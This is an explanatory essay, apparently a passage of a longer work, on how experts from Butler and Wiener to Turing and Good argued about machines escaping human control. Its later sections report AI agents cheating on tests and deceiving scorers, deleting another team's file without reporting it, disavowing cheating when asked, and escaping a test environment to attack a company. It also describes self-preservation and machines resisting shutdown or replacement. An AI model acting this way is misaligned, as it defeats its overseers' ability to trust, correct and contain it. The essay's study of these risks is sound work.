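# Superintelligence escaping human control: how experts first discussed the idea and how it was received

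## What does it mean for a machine to escape human control?

Since the 1950s, some scientists have argued that people may build a machine more capable than themselves and then be unable to control it. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, raised the possibility in 1951, and the American mathematician Norbert Wiener presented a version of it to a scientific audience in 1959. Other experts have disagreed ever since. Some thought it impossible, some thought it too far off to matter, and others thought that engineered diseases, or ordinary computing hazards such as malware and loss of privacy, deserved attention first. The idea has also entered regulation. The European Union's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that they must assess (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical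 Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*).

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Early writers on the subject often treated four claims as one: that machines can exceed human ability, that they can act faster than people can correct them, that they can pursue a goal their makers did not intend, and that they can resist being stopped. Any one of these can be true while the other three are false.

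Suppose a grower raising tomato seedlings in a greenhouse uses a computer program that forecasts frost and disease better than any gardener. Every morning the program prints its advice, and the grower reads it and decides what to do. The program exceeds human ability, at least at this one job, but the grower is still in control.

A crude controller might instead follow a single rule: if the thermometer reads above 25 degrees, open the greenhouse roof. The grower wants exactly that. One January night the thermometer breaks and reads 40, so the controller opens the roof, and the seedlings freeze before she is out of bed. The off switch works, but she reaches it too late to save them.

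A different program adjusts the lamps and heaters by trial and error over several weeks and keeps the settings that produce the tallest seedlings, because the grower told it to maximise height. She wanted sturdy plants, but warmth and dim light produce tall, pale, thin ones that flop over when she plants them out. The problem is a misspecified objective, meaning that the machine's goal differs from what its makers want. It arises here even though the program works slowly, the grower could step in on any day, and the program has less knowledge of gardening than a child.

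Finally, the installer might fit a backup battery so that the heaters survive a power cut. When the grower pulls the plug to stop them, they stay on. This is resistance only in a weak sense, because a person built it in on purpose. In the stronger sense, a machine works out for itself that it will fail at its task if someone switches it off, and it acts to prevent that. Uuk and colleagues explain that a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because these things help with almost any objective. This reasoning is called instrumental convergence. Such a system doesn't need to hate people or wish to live, but it does need to plan and to have some representation of its own off switch, so it is much more sophisticated than a heater with a battery.

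The claims about speed and goals therefore do not depend on superintelligence. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) made the point about speed expressly for machines that "do not in any way transcend man's intelligence". An expert who proved that no machine will ever outthink a person would refute the claim about ability, but not the claims about speed and goals. Similarly, examples of machines running too fast for their operators do not show that machines will one day rule, because that conclusion requires the claims in combination.

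Present-day researchers make finer distinctions. Uuk and colleagues looked for evidence of eight properties in AI systems. Reward hacking (scoring well through a loophole) and goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal from training) are ways a system can end up with an unintended goal. Self-preservation, strategic deception and autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself onto other computers, relate to resisting human control. The other three are agency, persuasion and situational awareness, which is a system's knowledge of its own circumstances. The list does not include speed, which Wiener stressed heavily.

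### Superintelligence, loss of control and takeover

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, and leaves open how anyone might build such a machine. A program that beats everyone at chess does not qualify, nor does a machine that only matches a competent person at every task. In the 1960s, the British statistician I. J. Good used the term "ultraintelligent machine" for the same idea.

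Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, redirect or stop a machine in time to prevent harm. The definition includes "in time" because of cases like the greenhouse roof. Official definitions differ in what they count. The EU Code refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", a passage quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). A heater that ignores its plug would come close to that if it were an AI model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, sets a much higher bar. Its definition covers only scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts it for planning emergency responses. Nothing in the greenhouse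 meets this definition, because the grower can always cut the wires. People can therefore disagree about whether an incident was a loss of control simply because they use different definitions.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think that most writers fail to define control. They define it as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them; for example, a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry. It follows that control comes in degrees, that one group can keep it while another loses it, and that people can lose some of it to AI far below the level of superintelligence. This usefully corrects the picture of a single dramatic moment, but the definition is very broad. By their account, such losses have been possible for a long time, so the definition is less useful for identifying what specifically worried Wiener and Good.

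Takeover is the strong form of loss of control, in which machines rather than people decide human affairs. It can happen without violence. Chin and colleagues report three mechanisms that Bales described in 2024. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Loss of control can also start with people. Uuk and colleagues use the International AI Safety Report's distinction between active loss of control, where a system works against oversight, and passive loss of control, where people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer follow what is going on.

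### Butler and Čapek

The passive route appeared in print first. In June 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the future novelist Samuel Butler (1863), who signed it "Cellarius". Butler argued that machines had developed from the lever to the giant steamship *Great Eastern* far faster than any animal or plant had changed, with human use taking the place of natural selection. People kept adding self-regulating power to their machines, and he predicted that this power would one day be to machines what intellect is to humans, making people the inferior race.

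Butler expected humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. The machines would treat them kindly because they would depend on people for repair and reproduction. He ends the letter by calling for "war to the death", in which people would destroy every machine. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he took the objection as proof that the servitude had begun. This is neat rhetoric but a useless argument, since no answer could count against it. But the proposal is an early and extreme case of relinquishment, an agreement to give up a technology because it is too dangerous. Of the four claims, Butler asserted that machines would exceed human ability and took the rest for granted. His machines never fight back, because people cannot bring themselves to stop building them.

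The Czech playwright Karel Čapek contributed the idea of a revolt with *R.U.R.*, which he wrote in 1920. It was performed in Prague in 1921 and in New York in 1922, according to Dennis G. Jerz's online introduction, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1999). The play introduced the word "robot", which Čapek's brother Josef coined from the Czech for drudgery or servitude. In the 1923 English version, workers make the Robots by mixing a chemical substitute for living matter in kneading troughs, not from metal, and Jerz compares the process to genetic engineering. The first robots were therefore engineered organisms, which fits a little awkwardly with the later habit of treating machines and engineered organisms as rival dangers.

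In Čapek's play, universities petition for limits on Robot production, but shareholders refuse, governments want soldiers and manufacturers want cheap labour. One of the factory's scientists admits that nobody has the courage to demand a halt. The Robots then seize weapons, ships and radio stations, and their organisation orders them to kill all mankind, preserve the factories and go back to work. The managers hope to bargain with the secret manuscript needed to make new Robots, but the general manager's wife has already burned it. A single man survives, and the Robots, unable to reproduce, are dying out by the million. Butler had argued that machines would be kind to people because they depended on them, but Čapek's Robots kill almost everyone despite the same dependence.

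### Why the fiction made the idea easy to dismiss

When scientists took up the subject, they referred to the earlier stories. Wiener mentioned Butler by name, and so did Turing, who cited *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler reworked his letter. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes this as the only time Turing mentioned loss of control. Reviewers had taken the machine chapters of *Erewhon* as a joke at Darwin's expense. Butler denied it, and scholars still disagree about how serious he was. Čapek complained that critics made too much of the Robots and, as Jerz records, said he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

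The bigger problem is that a play needs motives. Čapek's Robots kill because they want to be masters, and their leader says that slaughter and domination are what it takes to be human. A critic can fairly reply that machines have no such ambitions. That reply answers the play but not the examples of the broken thermometer and the tall seedlings, which involved no ambition at all. A reader who learned of the idea through the theatre may well think it settles the matter.

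Some early fiction was subtler, and showed machines causing harm without rebelling. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) gives a timeline of new ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk up to 1993, and four of its thirteen entries lead with a play, a novelette or a novel. One is Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which machines obey a rule to serve people and guard them from harm, and as a result interfere with every part of human life and lobotomise those who object. The story describes a misspecified objective years before Wiener's lecture.

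The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, observes in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that people in AI policy still often regard the subject as speculative and close to science fiction. IST's *Q&A* (2026) adds that real loss of control would probably come gradually, contrary to what Hollywood has taught people to expect. An idea's origin in novels is not evidence for or against it.

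### How experts received the idea

Experts' responses fall into four rough kinds, and it helps to know what each would need in order to be right.

**Denial** is the view that a machine cannot escape human control. Wiener found that the general public believed nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in, and he complained that people had "pooh-poohed" the danger for that reason. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, soon made an expert's case for denial. To succeed, a denier has to answer more than the claim about machines' ability.

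**Postponement** is the view that the concern is valid in principle but not urgent. This view is sound only if safeguards would take less time to develop than the danger would take to arrive, and its proponents have seldom estimated either. Good answered in 1970, in a passage that lukeprog reprints, that even a small chance of such enormous consequences made it "not too early" to consider the possibility.

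**Ranking** means accepting that the danger is real but putting others ahead of it. This is probably the most reasonable of the sceptical positions, and the hardest to check, because it requires a common scale for things as different as a pandemic and a machine that nobody has built. In a recent example, Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not a probability. They advise regulators with limited resources neither to dismiss the risk nor to divert effort from risks with stronger evidence. Their evidence stops with systems from mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026. They also say their method makes a danger with a complicated causal chain look less well supported than a simple one, even if the two are equally serious.

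**Acceptance** means treating the danger as a reason to act now, even without being sure of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes loss of control in its research agenda but acknowledges that assessing the risk still relies much more on prediction than on empirical science.

Plenty of people have held more than one of these views, sometimes in the same paper.

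### What kinds of record survive

Lectures show what one person was willing to say in public on a known date, but very little about what the audience thought. Papers give the arguments in full, often after some polishing. Wiener, for example, spoke in December 1959, and *Science* printed an adapted text the following May. Papers can also mislead readers about an idea's influence. Turing's remark about machines taking control appeared in print only after his death, so his contemporaries' silence doesn't show that they rejected it. Papers may also be unreliable on opposing views, since Wiener describes his opponents in his own words.

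Letters can record doubts that their writers kept out of print, but not every letter is a confession. Butler wrote his for a newspaper, under a false name. Polls are the only records that quantify opinion, but they cover only the people who answered, who at a small conference may be a few dozen people already interested in the subject. Panel reports show what a group was willing to sign, and they usually leave out the sharper disagreements.

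The record also has gaps, because much of the argument in the 1990s took place on the extropians mailing list, which began in 1991 and whose early members agreed to keep their discussions private. lukeprog wrote that this private period ended in 1998, but he conceded that he probably had the year wrong after a reader pointed out that the open archive included messages from 1996 and 1997.

### The main meetings

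Governments convened the last two gatherings in the list below. The countries at Bletchley commissioned the series that includes the 2026 volume by Bengio and colleagues, and the organisers of that volume intended it to inform the Indian summit, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The list also includes an essay, by Bill Joy, because of the meetings it prompted.

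- **December 1959, Chicago:** Wiener lectures to the American Association for the Advancement of Science.
- **1972, Villa Serbelloni, Italy:** AI researchers discuss possible threats from their own work.
- **March 1993, Ohio:** Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, presents his idea of the singularity at a NASA symposium.
- **April 2000, *Wired* magazine:** Joy, a leading computer scientist, publishes a warning about intelligent machines, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.
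- **July 2008, Oxford:** a conference on global catastrophic risks polls its participants on the odds of disaster.
- **February 2009, Asilomar, California:** a panel of AI researchers considers the long-term future of their field.
- **January 2015, Puerto Rico:** AI researchers and critics of AI development meet to discuss safety research.
- **January 2017, Asilomar, California:** a larger conference agrees on a set of principles for AI.
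- **November 2023, Bletchley Park, England:** governments hold the first AI Safety Summit.
- **February 2026, India:** governments, companies and researchers attend the AI Impact Summit.

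## Why did Norbert Wiener think machines could outrun their makers, and what did Arthur Samuel answer?

Norbert Wiener taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. On 27 December 1959 he spoke in Chicago to the Committee on Science in the Promotion of Human Welfare, part of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. His worry dated from 1949, when the *New York Times* asked him for an essay on the coming machine age and then rejected two drafts. The second draft survives, and *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, published by Freethink, quotes its warning that machines will do what people ask of them, which may differ from what people should have asked. By 1959 he could also point to a program that had learned to beat the man who wrote it.

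### Understanding that comes too late

Wiener began by attacking the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. People who believed this tended to conclude that the maker can step in at any moment and change what the machine does. Wiener conceded that perhaps people cannot in principle build a machine whose behaviour they could never understand. But he argued that understanding it "sooner or later" is no use if the machine finishes the job first, so human criticism of it "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared this to driving, where a car may hit a wall before the driver can see it and brake.

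Wiener's argument requires only that a person takes longer to understand what a machine is doing than the machine takes to do it. Ordinary computers of the 1950s already met that condition on long calculations.

### The checkers program

Wiener's evidence came from IBM's learning program for checkers (draughts in Britain). In a simple game such as noughts and crosses, a player can choose each move by working through every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game. Checkers has too many sequences for this to be practical. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune* magazine, put the number of possible choices at 10 to the power of 40. The program therefore looked only a few moves ahead and estimated the value of each position it could reach. It did this by adding up features such as pieces gained or lost and freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight.

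Wiener explained that in the simplest game-playing machines the weights never change, so an opponent who finds a trick can use it forever. A learning machine periodically stops playing, reviews the record of past games, and calculates which weights would have matched the wins better than the losses. It then uses the new weights when it resumes play.

An invented example shows why this can surprise the programmer. Suppose he gives a piece a weight of 5 and each extra available move a weight of 1. The program then refuses to give up a piece for three extra moves, because the trade scores −5 + 3 = −2. After several hundred games, the weights have changed to 4 and 2, and the program accepts the same trade because it now scores −4 + 6 = +2. The programmer can read the new weights off the machine immediately, but he would have to study the games to see why the program wins with them.

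Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs were markedly better than the person who had programmed them. It is less clear how long the advantage lasted. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report, he said the machine beat its inventor systematically until the inventor learned a little more about checkers. Later that year, Burck wrote that the machine beat its inventor consistently.

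Wiener concluded from this that learning machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers, which stretches the word "control". The program escaped control only in that its maker could not foresee its moves. It still followed the rules of checkers, people could still stop it, and it played the endgame clumsily because it used one strategy throughout the game. The example supports the narrower but still important conclusion that a programmer can fix a machine's goal and be unable to predict how the machine will pursue it.

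### The off switch and the bottle factory

Wiener argued that people could lose control of a machine even if they could always switch it off, because they might not know when to do so. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be healthy but who cannot stand up because he no longer senses where his limbs are.

His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, buried in unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener gave no other figures, so the following ones are invented. Suppose that the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day at a cost of 5 cents each, and that from 1 January nobody wants any more. From then on:

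surplus = daily output × days of delay

If the owner notices after 180 days, he has 18 million unwanted bottles, which cost him $900,000. If he started with $450,000, he went bankrupt on day 90, even though the off switch worked the whole time. If the factory runs twice as fast, his money lasts 45 days, so he has to notice in half the time to be as safe as before. Wiener's rule was that people's understanding of their machines should improve in step with the machines' performance.

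The owner could also have avoided the surplus, however long he stayed away, by programming the factory to make only what it could sell. The harm in this example therefore requires both a wrong goal and a late correction. That is why Wiener made his best-known sentence conditional. He wrote that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

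A sceptic could fairly say that the owner was negligent to go six months without checking the warehouse, when walking over to look would have been easy.

### War games and slaves

The war example is harder to dismiss. Wiener thought it quite likely that someone would use learning machines to decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. Its programmers would have to train it on war games, and a game needs a rule for who has won. If that rule differs from what the country wants, the machine may win the game by sacrificing the nation's survival. The programmers cannot test the rule against experience or take back a mistake.

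Wiener's comparison with slavery is much weaker. Owners want a slave to be intelligent, so that he can help them, but also obedient, and Wiener held that complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together. He imagined a clever Greek philosopher who belonged to a duller Roman and ended up directing him. He said that as machines operate at a higher level, the dominance of machines that Samuel Butler foresaw comes nearer. But an intelligent slave was hard to command because he had wishes of his own from before anyone enslaved him, and Wiener gave no reason to expect such wishes in a machine.

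Wiener was cautious about how soon machines would reach that level. He expected the brain to remain better at some level of reasoning for a long time at least, even if that level kept rising. Some of his friends expected machines to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to guess. He ended the lecture with another mismatch of speeds, between a scientist's short life and the slow course of science. Because scientists cannot see far along that course, he argued, they should not assume that using new powers faster is always better.

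### Samuel's reply

Wiener had used the checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM to argue against a view that Samuel himself held. *Science* printed Samuel's answer on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints its central passages, which begin by criticizing Wiener's fairy tales: "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic".

Samuel argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people put into it comes out. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions that follow from these by rules the programmer wrote. When the checkers program seems to be setting a trap, for example, it is carrying out Samuel's goal of winning by Samuel's method for choosing moves. It can do nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed. Samuel concluded that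 anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

This is a good answer to the comparison with slavery. If all of a machine's goals come from its programmer, it has no wishes of its own, so making it cleverer will not by itself make it rebellious.

Samuel's reply does not answer Wiener's example of the bottle factory. Samuel could correctly say that the factory has no will, does not work by magic, and makes bottles only because its owner instructed it to, but the owner would still be bankrupt. Samuel's phrase "as specified" is the weak point, because what a person specifies can differ from what he intends, and Wiener's argument about purpose concerns that difference. Samuel's premise makes the argument stronger, since a machine that does only what its instructions require will not stop when the warehouse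 is full unless it was instructed to.

The claim that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in has the same kind of problem, because "put in" can mean two things. The claim is true if it means that everything the machine does has a cause in its program and data, and Wiener had no need to deny that. If it means that the programmer already knew what would come out, Samuel's own program is a counterexample, because he supplied the method for adjusting its weights but their values came from the games.

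Samuel also conceded more than he seems to have noticed when he mentioned subsidiary intentions, because a machine that derives its own intermediate goals may derive one that its programmer never considered and would have forbidden. This possibility matters for I. J. Good's argument about the power switch.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the leading AI researchers of the time, more or less accepted the half of Samuel's final dilemma that he thought absurd. Burck reported their view that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer, since genes program him at birth and experience programs him afterward.

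### How others took it

The newspapers wrote about machines taking over, the part of the dispute where Samuel's case was strongest. Freethink reproduces one clipping with the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil" and another, from 1960, in which IBM experts assure readers that electronic brains pose no such threat. In his published lecture, Wiener called machines effective and dangerous but not evil, so the claim in the first headline was easier for Samuel to rebut than what Wiener had written.

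Some people in the field had the opposite worry, that hostility to the idea of machine intelligence was holding back research. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, wrote a paper in 1960, *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, to improve the climate for this work. He treated intelligence as a matter of degree with many dimensions, so that a machine could be ahead of people in one and far behind in another. This view fits the checkers program well, and it removes the sharp line between thinking and calculation that those who deny machines can think would like to defend.

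Samuel did not change his mind. He began *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) by stating that the subject "is neither a myth nor a threat to man".

By February 1964, a month before his death, Wiener had moved closer to Samuel's view. Asked whether machines might get the upper hand, he told U.S. News & World Report that the danger was real but was essentially "intellectual laziness". He said robots taking over the earth were science fiction, unless people decided to leave everything to "Tin Mike". If machines became smarter than people, he said, that would be suicide and not murder. He thought people were using computers intelligently in about 10 per cent of cases, though he gave no basis for the figure. He still warned that a badly chosen criterion could produce a computer that technically wins a war but destroys everything. He said people needed systems that would show them what happens if they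 press the button in different circumstances, and when not to press it.

He did not think anyone could undo the knowledge of how to build computers, but he pointed out that nobody has to use a new weapon immediately. Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, told the same magazine that trying to stop computer technology was like trying to stop a river, and that the sensible course was to build dams. Fano also compared the computer to a knife, which nobody bans even though people kill with it. The comparison misses Wiener's point because a computer, unlike a knife, can keep acting for six months after its owner has stopped paying attention.

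*Fortune* published a long article on the subject that October. In it, Burck sorted the public's fears into three kinds. He dismissed the fear that computers would cause mass unemployment, and he doubted that they would become so intelligent as to push people into an inferior role. He took fairly seriously the fear that their neat answers would tempt people to stop making important decisions themselves.

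On the second fear he relied heavily on Samuel, who by now expected programs that would modify their own rules, and programs that would instruct a machine to design and build a more powerful one. But Samuel thought people would stay in charge, because they would have to show the machine how to do each of these things, and would need to understand more than it did to do so. He allowed one apparent exception, that someone might build a machine that was as complex as the brain and acted independently of people. He thought this was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

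As reassurance, Burck added other people's estimate that copying the brain would cost more than a quintillion dollars (10^18), but his own figures come to far less. He gave 10 billion cells at 5 cents each, with about 100 connections per cell at 1 cent each, which comes to $10.5 billion. Even with 10,000 connections for every cell, the most he mentioned for any of them, the total is about $1 trillion, a millionth of the printed sum. The calculation was strangely careless, though nobody could have built such a machine in 1964 at any price, because nobody knew how the connections ran.

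Others in the same article make Wiener's argument about purpose. David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur Kobler had warned in *Science* that military computers might react so quickly that the people nominally in charge would have no time to judge. They wanted humans to review anything machines did in human affairs until people could say more exactly what they wanted from them. The psychologist Ulric Neisser reversed Samuel's main point, arguing that people should be careful with machines because they lack anything like a human will. If machines really thought as people do, he said, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. But a computer pursues only the assigned problem, whereas a person serves many motives at once and can be expected to do the right thing in a situation nobody foresaw.

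Burck called the warnings of Johnson and Kobler one-sided and speculative, but added that "only fools will not be given pause by them". He trusted that any company that handed its judgement to a machine would lose out to its competitors. That may be true of bottle makers, but it offers little reassurance about a machine that decides when to start a war.

### Samuel looks back in 1981

Seventeen years after Wiener's death, the mathematician P. R. Masani asked Samuel to comment on an older paper by Wiener, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. Samuel told Masani that he disagreed with Wiener so much that it was very hard to write a satisfactory review.

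In the surviving drafts, Samuel (1981) praised the older paper, which he dated to 1952, as level-headed. By contrast, he wrote that the Chicago lecture and other later writings showed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". In one draft he called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", and in another he accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

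Yet in the same drafts Samuel conceded that computers had far exceeded Wiener's expectations in handling information, although the automatic factory had come more slowly than Wiener predicted. In 1952 Wiener had thought that the brain's complexity would keep machines severely limited, and had denied that they would soon turn speech into writing, translate languages or do a librarian's work without human help. Samuel thought Wiener had been too quick to deny this. He now expected computers to enter many of the areas Wiener had ruled out, and he supposed that these developments would have made Wiener's obsession worse.

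By Samuel's own account, Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he believed computers would stay limited. In his concession, Samuel gave up that belief, but he remained calm. He justified this by quoting another line from the 1952 paper, which he judged still valid, where Wiener wrote that the dangers of machines come from no independent will and are only "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". But a factory that ruins its owner by following a foolish instruction fits that description exactly. By 1981 the two men's written positions agreed on where the danger comes from, but differed over how large it was and whether it was fair to bring the computer into it.

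The absence of disasters by 1981 counts against anyone who expected one by then, but Wiener had set no date. He had described what to expect when a machine has the wrong purpose and acts too fast to correct, and few machines of the 1970s could act freely enough for people to test his prediction.

### What current agents do

AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, now provide a better test. They often work faster than people can follow, and their developers train them with rewards. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has tested 20 models and publishes its safety results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker lists the relevant behaviour, reward hacking, under loss of control and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds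 that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that the testers repeated each variant five times.

Some of the rates in the table come from Gray Swan's own page. Faisal, TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported the others from the same test in December 2026.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
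|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little. According to Faisal, the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too wide to be noise. In 1,000 opportunities like those in the test, the best model would cheat about 8 times and the worst about 628 times. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

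One of the test cases resembles Wiener's examples. An agent had to free space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent had followed its instructions in the narrow sense, because it had freed the space. An operator who found out the next morning could still switch the agent off, but the file would already be gone.

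Samuel's account of causes holds up well here, because the behaviour can be explained without magic or a will. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar, says models often pick up the habit in training, because a model whose reward depends on a check can learn to satisfy the check and skip the work. In that sense, the developers did put the cheating in. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts and found that they took them at rates from 0% to 13.9%, which varied with the style of training.

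Samuel's claim that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's has held up much worse. No developer wanted an agent that deletes a colleague's file, and a misunderstood request cannot always explain such behavior. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that exploited bugs in the scoring code, showed awareness that users did not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. Samuel assumed that a programmer writes out how the machine should proceed. Developers today mostly build artificial neural networks and adjust their connections automatically over many examples. The "self-learning" machines of the 1960s similarly strengthened a connection after a successful response, but Samuel discussed them only as part of an exception he considered unlikely. He expected people's control to grow with their understanding, but training networks this way lets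 developers build a capable system without first understanding how it works.

Wiener's arguments about purpose and speed have held up well. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages while they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A person would need more than 1,100 hours to read all the messages at one minute each.

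The same evidence goes against Wiener's comparison with slavery, which implies that more intelligent machines will be less obedient. In July 2026, CyberScoop reported that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute had found no link in their tests between how capable a model was and how readily it cheated. They blamed training methods instead. In Gray Swan's results, some of the newest models cheated least, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less often than Claude Opus 5. Developers can evidently reduce cheating, at least in tests, without making their models less intelligent.

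## How did Turing and Good reason from a clever machine to one that takes control?

Wiener and Samuel argued mostly about machines that people had already built or soon would. Alan Turing and I. J. Good instead imagined a machine that could outthink any person, which nobody knew how to build, and tried to work out what would happen next. They had broken German codes together at Bletchley Park during the war and were already discussing intelligent machines there, according to Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

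### Turing's two talks of 1951

Turing (1951) said in *Can digital computers think?*, a BBC talk broadcast on 15 May, that a machine able to think might think better than people do. Even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this to being overtaken by pigs or rats, which he said people no longer worry about because they have lived with both animals for a long time without seeing them get much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was much closer, "remote but not astronomically remote", and would almost certainly arrive within a thousand years if it arrived at all.

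In the BBC talk, the harm is humiliation, and people can still turn the machines off. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, went further before a smaller audience, the '51 Society in Manchester. He assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible. Such machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so he thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. He also predicted opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, and teased that they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

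Turing's argument does not justify his "therefore". He gave reasons to expect machines to surpass people in intelligence, but none to think that greater intelligence leads to control. The cleverest mathematician at a university, for example, rarely runs it. Turing also did not explain what goals the machines would have, or why turning off the power, which he had mentioned in his BBC talk, would no longer help.

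BBC listeners had heard the opposite view ten days earlier from the physicist Douglas Hartree. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, describes how Hartree opened the series by insisting that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly", which is close to what Samuel told Wiener nine years later. Jones gives the station's usual audience in 1949 as around 90,000 per broadcast. Turing's joking manner has also made his argument easy to dismiss. Jack Copeland, who edited a 2004 collection of Turing's papers, called this part of the talks "comic-strip stuff".

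### Good's lecture at IBM

Turing expected machines to improve by learning and by talking to each other, but he did not describe machines that design better machines. The mathematician John von Neumann came close to that idea in a 1949 lecture quoted by lukeprog. He argued that automata below a certain size can build only simpler automata, but larger ones can build automata more complex than themselves, and the process can become "explosive". He was discussing complexity in general and did not predict that machines would overtake people.

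Good applied the same idea to intelligence on 17 December 1958, a year before Wiener spoke in Chicago. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), the printed version of a lecture at IBM, dealt mostly with nerve cells, the brain and learning, and more briefly with the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. Good was not very impressed with the perceptron, and the first achievement he credited to its inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, was choosing a good name and getting a lot of publicity.

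On the last page, Good wrote that once people had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would then clearly occur. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Good spent only one sentence on the difficulty of giving a machine the right purpose, which Wiener took up a year later.

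Good expected a mechanical brain to be of little use until it was near a critical size, so the world would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many superb ones. He wanted researchers to work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because partial successes would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1988.

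### One oracle for the United Nations

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good's chapter in a 1962 book he edited, described a route to the explosion. He thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build one to match a human baby, at many times the expense, and a baby Newton would cost a little more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

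Good worried that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, which would prevent an intelligence explosion. His solution was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. That would keep the process going, but people should be especially wary of enlarging a machine that puts itself first.

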